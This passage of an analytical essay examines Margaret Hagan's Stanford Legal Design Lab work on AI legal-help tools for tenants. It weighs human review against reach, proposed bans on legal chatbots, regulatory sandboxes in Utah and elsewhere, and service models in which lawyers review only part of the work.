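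None of the gates tests whether people do better with a tool than with no help, so a tool could leave people better off and still fail. The gates also guard against serious failures that a good average can hide. The team that built a phone system for a housing hotline decided that turning away an eligible caller should count as an outright failure, however well the system did otherwise. An average can also hide worse results for some groups. Sargeant describes an Australian tool that sorted requests for free legal help. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.67 overall but 0.54 for older people.

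The teams also asked whether anyone could undo a mistake. An early version of the phone system could tell a caller that she didn't qualify and end the call. She might never have called again, and no staff member would have known about the mistake. The team replaced the rejection with a provisional flag for a person to review. Another team built a tool to look for defects in eviction notices. It accepted more errors in return for speed because an attorney would check each result before it reached the tenant.

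Whether someone can undo a mistake depends partly on how much time they have. A tenant can ask a court to undo a default judgment, but the lockout team's project shows how hard that is with only days left.

The eviction notice team sorted risks into those the tool reduces, those it inherits from the existing process without making them worse, and those it creates. The students found one created risk when they audited their tool and saw that it was storing tenants' names, addresses and incomes. They removed those fields. This sorting compares the tool with human staff, which can be misleading for someone who would have had no help. A volunteer can misread a notice, so the same error by the tool counts as an inherited risk, even though it is a new risk for a tenant who would never have met the volunteer.

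The same team argued that safety depends on the tool and its reviewers together. In their example, which uses hypothetical percentages, a tool that is 70% accurate with mandatory attorney review is safer than one that is 95% accurate without it. In another version of the class report, the Stanford Legal Design Lab says more cautiously that the first tool "might ultimately be safer".

The caution is right. Out of 100 notices, the first tool gets 30 wrong and the second gets five. The attorney has to catch more than 25 of the first tool's 30 errors, or about 83%, to let fewer than five through. That may be realistic if the tool shows its evidence, and the team had it give the statute, a reason and an exact quotation for every verdict. It is less realistic for a tired reviewer with a stack of notices, especially when experienced reviewers disagree about what counts as a defect. Sargeant found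 no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK that checked whether human oversight works.

### When harms count for more than benefits

An invented example, not Hagan's, shows what the release principle assumes. Suppose 100 tenants face eviction and a legal aid office can offer one of two tools. Compared with no help, an unsupervised tool lets 40 tenants keep homes they would have lost, but causes 10 to lose homes they would have kept. A supervised tool reaches fewer people because staff have limited time. It lets 20 tenants keep homes they would have lost and causes one to lose a home they would have kept.

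The better choice depends on how much a harm counts relative to a protection. If one harm counts as much as *w* protections, the unsupervised tool scores 40 − 10*w* and the supervised tool scores 20 − *w*. The scores are equal when *w* is about 2.2.

| Weight of one harm (*w*) | Unsupervised tool | Supervised tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 19 |
| 2.2 | 18 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | −10 | 15 |

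If a harm counts the same as a protection, the unsupervised tool is clearly better. If a harm counts more than about 2.2 times as much, the supervised tool is better. Between 2.2 and 4 times, the unsupervised tool is still better than nothing, but the office should choose the supervised one. If the office had no staff to supervise a tool, releasing the unsupervised one would be better than nothing as long as a harm counted less than 4 times as much as a protection, but the students' principle would still forbid it.

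In this example, each harm and each protection involves one home, so the size of the loss can't explain why a harm should count more than twice as much as a protection. Someone who prefers the supervised tool has to believe that a home lost because of the office's tool is worse than a home lost because nobody helped. One reason to believe this is that the office is responsible for a document it gives a tenant in a way that it isn't for a call it never answered. Another is that the tool harms different tenants from the ones it protects, and those it harms couldn't judge the risk they were taking. The students also stressed that the failures were predictable, so a provider that released the tool anyway would know that some tenants would lose their homes because of it.

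Withholding the unsupervised tool also does predictable harm, since the office protects 20 fewer tenants if it offers only the supervised version. A tenant who has lost her home may not care whether the cause was a bad document or a busy phone line. A tenant who didn't yet know which group she would be in might sensibly choose the unsupervised tool. The students' principle is defensible, but it rests on a moral view about the harms a provider causes, which better data on accuracy can't prove right or wrong.

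However, better data could make the disagreement matter less. If faster reviews let the same staff reach 60% more tenants with the same results, the supervised tool would protect 32 tenants and leave fewer than two worse off. It would then be slightly better even for someone who gives a harm and a protection equal weight.

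## Guardrails instead of bans, and how her emphasis changed

A legal aid office can withhold a risky tool only from its own clients, but a court or legislature can forbid people to use AI for legal problems, or forbid companies to offer it. Hagan argued against such bans in May 2024, when Poggio asked her about the rules on unauthorized practice of law. She said that AI was not going away and that people would use ChatGPT, Gemini and similar chatbots more and more, so regulators should try to improve the technology and protect consumers while letting them benefit from it.

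Her argument combines a factual claim, that a ban would fail, with a moral one, that a ban would deprive people of real help. These claims are in tension, because a ban that everyone ignored would deprive nobody of help. If more people obeyed the ban, more people could lose help, but more would also avoid bad advice.

### Would a ban fail?

The Bay Area lawsuits that KQED reported on show that people have not waited for permission to use AI for legal help. But those people were free to use it, so the lawsuits don't show what people would do under a ban.

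A ban on litigants using AI would be hard to enforce. A judge can check whether a cited case exists but can't reliably tell competent AI prose from a careful person's, and the Bay Area researchers found that detection software can't either. The ban would mostly affect people who read the court's rules and follow them.

A ban on companies is different, because there are few big chatbot companies and users can sue them. One such proposal, New York's Senate Bill S7263, would bar chatbots from giving legal or medical advice and let users sue the chatbots' owners, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots*. The bill passed a Senate committee 6–0, and the legislature was still considering it in August. Its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, pointed to chatbots that gave users false medical license numbers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *New York’s Anti-AI Bill Looks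 Like Protectionism* (2026).

In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects that the threat of lawsuits may lead companies to restrict, filter or drop legal chatbots. If so, Hagan's factual claim is too strong, because New York might stop the most popular chatbots from answering a tenant's question about her eviction notice, even though it can't remove every AI model from the world.

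### Would a ban cost people help?

If it passes, the New York bill could also force two tools for tenants to shut down, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026). Roxanne AI deals with bad housing conditions, and Depositron helps people recover security deposits. The minutes record a talk that Sateesh Nori, a New York tenants' lawyer who has helped develop both tools, gave to a committee on regulatory reform.

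Whether tenants would lose real help depends on how well such tools work, and there is little evidence about the outcomes of any AI legal help. The moral claim is most plausible for tasks like writing a letter to recover a deposit, because a mediocre letter may still succeed and a bad one seldom leads to anyone losing a home. The claim is weaker for a chatbot that drafts sworn court papers that nobody checks.

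A partly effective ban could be worse than either a fully effective one or none. A small nonprofit has more reason to fear a lawsuit than a litigant typing at home does, so the nonprofit might shut down its carefully built tool while tenants turn to any chatbot that still answers. Existing rules already have a similar effect. Utah's committee found that the risk of breaking them deters some legal service providers with limited resources from using AI at all.

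### What each guardrail would catch

Hagan told Poggio that someone should regularly audit the chatbots people are most likely to use, and rank them. Audits could catch invented laws, outdated rules and answers for the wrong state in products that no court or legal aid office controls. The audits would have to be regular because companies keep changing their models. A public ranking gives a company a reason to fix what the auditors find, but only if it cares how it does on legal questions. Escher and colleagues showed that large-scale audits are feasible, though theirs measured little about the quality of the answers.

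She also wanted "explicit, well-defined, engineer-friendly benchmarks", which are sets of test questions with agreed standards for a good answer. Engineers can rerun a benchmark after each change to an AI tool to see whether the tool has become worse. In December 2025, Hagan presented a list of legal help tasks in seven categories at the JURIX conference in Turin. Stanford Legal Design Lab explains that people can test whether an AI calculates deadlines safely or drafts a person's story without inventing facts, but not whether it is "good at legal help".

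Benchmarks have proved hard to write. The student teams in Hagan's 2026 class expected their legal aid partners to give them standards for accuracy and safety, but none existed. The students spent hours going through examples with attorneys who could recognize a good answer but had never written down what made it good. The team working on eviction notices finished its first benchmark only after building the prototype that the benchmark was meant to test.

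In their December 2024 article, Hagan and Groff recommend starting with tenants who need repairs and attempting evictions later, because evictions have higher stakes and more complicated workflows. This limits the damage from errors that other guardrails miss. A tenant can send a second repair letter if the first one cites the wrong law. Repair and eviction problems aren't always separate, though, because a tenant who withholds rent over a broken heater may soon face an eviction case.

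Professional review can catch a legal mistake before a client relies on it. Hagan expected early experiments to happen behind the scenes, for instance with software that suggests answers to a lawyer or volunteer on a hotline. She saw "a lot more hesitancy" about giving tools directly to consumers, because nobody would review the output.

A legal aid office can use all of these guardrails on a tool it runs, but a tenant who asks ChatGPT at home benefits from audits and benchmarks at most. The guardrails give the least protection to people like this tenant, on whom Hagan largely bases her case against a ban.

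### Replacing a rule with an assessment of risk

The rule against unauthorized practice restricts who can give legal advice, regardless of how good the advice is or how much harm a mistake could do. Hagan and Groff favor regulatory sandboxes, which relax such rules for approved services. A company applies, and the regulator works out what could go wrong, sets conditions, and tracks harm once people use the service. A letter requesting repairs might need only light checks, while an eviction defense might need a lawyer's review.

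Their main example was Minnesota, which they said was moving forward with a sandbox for AI that helps self-represented litigants. The plan came from a group that the state bar appointed in early 2023, according to the Minnesota State Bar Association's *MSBA AI Working Group Final Report and Recommendations*. There is no sign that the sandbox ever opened. The Utah Courts' *AI Legal Tech Approved Minutes* (2025), which cover a Utah committee's survey of other states, listed Utah and Washington as having pilot programs but mentioned Minnesota only for allowing some people who aren't lawyers to do limited legal work. The committee's May 2026 minutes recorded only that Minnesota had "explored" reform.

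Utah's sandbox, which Minnesota meant to build on, opened in August 2020. The committee's draft report, in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), describes discouraging results. The sandbox approved one service with little or no lawyer involvement, but that service never launched. Three others combined software with some work by lawyers. Two full-time employees and a volunteer board did the vetting, without technology experts. Consumers made very few complaints for the number of services provided, but the data were limited, and nobody collects comparable data on complaints about ordinary lawyers. Meanwhile, chatbot makers released their products to the public without seeking Utah's approval.

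This is a problem for Hagan and Groff because Utah's sandbox, which is their model, produced almost no evidence about the risks of AI help. The idea may still be sound. Utah opened its sandbox more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and a company has little reason to apply if it can operate outside the sandbox with a disclaimer. At least one early applicant, SixFifty, did that. The sandbox may also have done some good that had little to do with AI. In June 2025, a speaker on Legal Talk Network's *New Data on Arizona and Utah’s Innovations After 5 Years* (2025) said the reforms in the two states had widened the range of people served, though lawyers still ran many of the new services.

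Utah's committee now proposes to exempt a technology tool from the rule if it carries clear notices that it is not an attorney, that users' conversations with it are not confidential and that it can make mistakes. Texas has a similar exemption for software. Utah's proposal would remove the legal uncertainty that Hagan and Groff complained about, but it would also drop the risk assessment they wanted in its place. A frightened tenant can still believe a wrong deadline from the tool after reading the notices.

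Colorado's policy is closer to their idea. For three years, its regulators will not prosecute providers that meet certain conditions, such as supervision by a lawyer or other quality checks. The policy excludes cases about incarceration, safety or child custody, where mistakes can be especially serious, but it does not exclude eviction cases.

### A court, a bar president and a tenants' lawyer

Hagan's position in 2024 was moderate. On the day of her interview, Law360 also ran Poggio's *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants* (2024), which reported much sharper views. The federal court for the Eastern District of Missouri had forbidden self-represented litigants to use generative AI to draft any part of a filing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Missouri AI Rules Could Impede Access to Justice*, its rule was the only one of at least 22 court rules on AI to ban AI drafting for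 this group alone.

Stuart Levi, a lawyer who co-chairs a New York committee on AI and the courts, gave the best reason for the ban. Someone without legal training may find an AI-written brief convincing and not realize that the cases are wrong. A lawyer can check them and risks losing their license. But Stephen Gillers, a legal ethics scholar at New York University, argued that courts can't stop people from using AI any more than they can stop them from consulting a library book.

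Such a ban might achieve little. In a Missouri state case from the same year, a man without a lawyer filed an appeal brief in which nearly all the citations were fictitious, and the court ordered him to pay $10,000 toward the other side's legal fees. He said that a "consultant" who claimed to be an attorney had written it and that he hadn't known about the AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks court orders on AI use. If he was telling the truth, a ban on his own use of AI would not have helped him.

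The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri has since dropped its ban. By September 2024, it had posted a notice, still on its *Self-Represented Litigants (SRL)* page, that anyone who files a document is responsible for its contents, including any part written by AI. One of the court's judges also requires a certificate that any AI-written text will be checked, as Husch Blackwell's *Navigating the New Frontier* explains. Making people responsible is fairer than banning a tool they may need, but it doesn't help them check citations.

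Richard Lewis, then president of the New York State Bar Association, told Poggio that people without lawyers can't simply rely on AI to save their cases. He said they need to know some law and how AI can hurt them if they use it badly. Hagan's students later found evidence for this when stressed users trusted the students' lockout tool too much. Lewis also called limited legal services by nonlawyers "an abject failure", relying mostly on research from abroad. His objection doesn't account for tenants who can't get a lawyer, although his association's task force had accepted that AI can make legal guidance easier to reach.

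Nori thought that anger over unauthorized practice was "misplaced" and that the profession no longer needed the rule against it. His best argument came from his New York University clinic, where about 15 people answered some 50,000 hotline requests with help from an AI tool. He also said, without offering evidence, that a trained AI could give answers that were "probably, like, 99.9% accurate". His clinic used its tool more cautiously than that number suggests, since the tool advised the staff and they answered the callers.

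Hagan shares Lewis's concern about advice that nobody reviews, and Nori's impatience with rules that leave people without help. She and Groff propose relaxing those rules under a regulator's supervision rather than abolishing them. The two deposit and repair tools that Nori now fears losing resemble the lower-stakes projects Hagan and Groff recommended.

### From lists of risks to new services

In 2023, the Stanford Legal Design Lab was mostly gathering questions. It collected stakeholders' fears in the spring, and in the autumn Hagan asked how to measure errors and harms. The Lab also invited proposals on how to hold AI models accountable for the public good, for a December workshop that Hagan helped organize.

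In early 2024, after a conference session with several hundred people, the Stanford Legal Design Lab reported "cautious optimism" about AI. The phrase describes the audience, not Hagan. Only 38 people answered the poll, and all of them had chosen to attend a session on AI. The Lab itself repeated Hagan's complaint that people discussed risk too vaguely, and called for a shared framework for setting priorities and preventing harm. It was also compiling a list of "high-impact, lower-risk" tasks for developers.

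The tone was bolder by December 2024, when Hagan and Groff wrote that AI offered a chance to reverse the growth of the justice gap in a way not possible before. They had just attended a summit at Stanford where technology companies showed their products, and they were asking law firms for support. That may explain some of the enthusiasm, and it is hard to know how much of it was Hagan's rather than Groff's.

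The Lab spent much of 2025 on prototypes, including the one for accommodation letters in San Bernardino. At the summit that autumn, it named both "too much chilling regulation" and tools released without enough safety testing as threats to progress. It linked the two threats because one badly tested tool can hurt people and lead to rules that block good tools.

In 2026, Hagan went further in a post about a working paper on civil justice reform. She had interviewed eleven professionals about nine ways to achieve lasting change, and now suggested AI as a tenth. She argued that legal help might no longer have to be rationed, because AI can provide legal information at almost no extra cost. While the 2023 workshop had asked how to hold AI accountable, she now wrote that people can hold a court accountable if effective AI tools exist and it chooses not to use them.

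Hagan's emphasis changed mostly because her work did. In 2023 she was studying chatbots that other people had made, and by 2026 she was helping legal aid offices build tools they could supervise. It is reasonable to trust supervised tools more. From the start, she had also wanted to compare AI with having no help, so her argument always included the benefits. She remained cautious about unsupervised use. In summer 2026, she and Al Haider wrote that none of the class's five tools was ready for immediate public release, and they endorsed the principle that "better than nothing" is not a good enough reason to release one.

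Hagan did change how much she expects AI to achieve. Her latest plans depend on that expectation, because some of them reduce the human review that her caution relied on.

### When lawyers review only some of the work

Hagan's 2026 essay on new service models, which probably appeared after the class report, uses invented organizations to show how AI could help many more people. In most of the models, a lawyer checks the work before anyone relies on it, though in some the lawyer checks only part of it.

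One scenario is set in a network of 21 health clinics. A patient mentions an eviction notice, and in ten minutes in the waiting room, software asks her questions and drafts her answer to the lawsuit. It offers "a potential lawyer review" before she files. This scenario doesn't fit the release principle, because the patient can't tell whether the draft is good enough. It also doesn't fit Hagan's own proposal to match oversight to risk, because the software calculates the filing deadline, a task for which Hagan wants near-perfect accuracy.

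Compulsory review would not be very expensive here. The clinics find 6,000 legal problems a year. At 20 minutes each, the time Hagan allows in another of her models, an attorney would need 2,000 hours to review them all, or roughly one full-time job. Reviewing only the eviction answers would take less time.

In another model, six community workers use a tool to file 1,200 appeals a year for people denied public benefits, and attorneys check a sample each month. This is closer to what the lockout team wanted, which was for a trained person, not necessarily a lawyer, to check the output. But Hagan leaves the legal substance to the tool, so the worker may not be able to spot a legal mistake. If the tool mishandled one appeal in 50, or 24 a year, and attorneys checked ten appeals a month, they would see two or three of the mishandled ones a year. That might be enough for them to notice a pattern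 and fix the tool, but the fix would come too late for most of the people affected.

The largest model would clear 400,000 criminal records in two years, with attorneys handling only the cases that the software flags as difficult. Hagan has a practical reason to avoid full review, since at 20 minutes per case it would take about 33 attorneys working full-time for both years. But the software then determines which of its own decisions a person will see, which seems to fail the class's gate on human control. Attorneys could at least check random samples of the cases it didn't flag and of the people it ruled out.

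Hagan presents these as services that could exist within two years if the technology is accurate and safe, so they don't contradict the release principle outright. But she doesn't say what evidence would justify moving from full review to reviewing only a sample, or from a sample to optional review.

A project presented at her 2025 summit suggests one way to get that evidence. The People's Law School in British Columbia runs Beagle+, a chatbot that answers the public's legal questions directly. Its developers tested it on 42 real questions until they reported 99% accuracy. That figure can't be the simple percentage of right answers, because one mistake in 42 would lower it to 97.6%. After the launch, lawyers read every one of the first 5,400 conversations and scored them for safety and value. These reviews came too late to correct an answer for the person who had asked, so the method suits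 general information better than court papers. But they give the organization a much better basis for deciding how many later conversations it needs to read.
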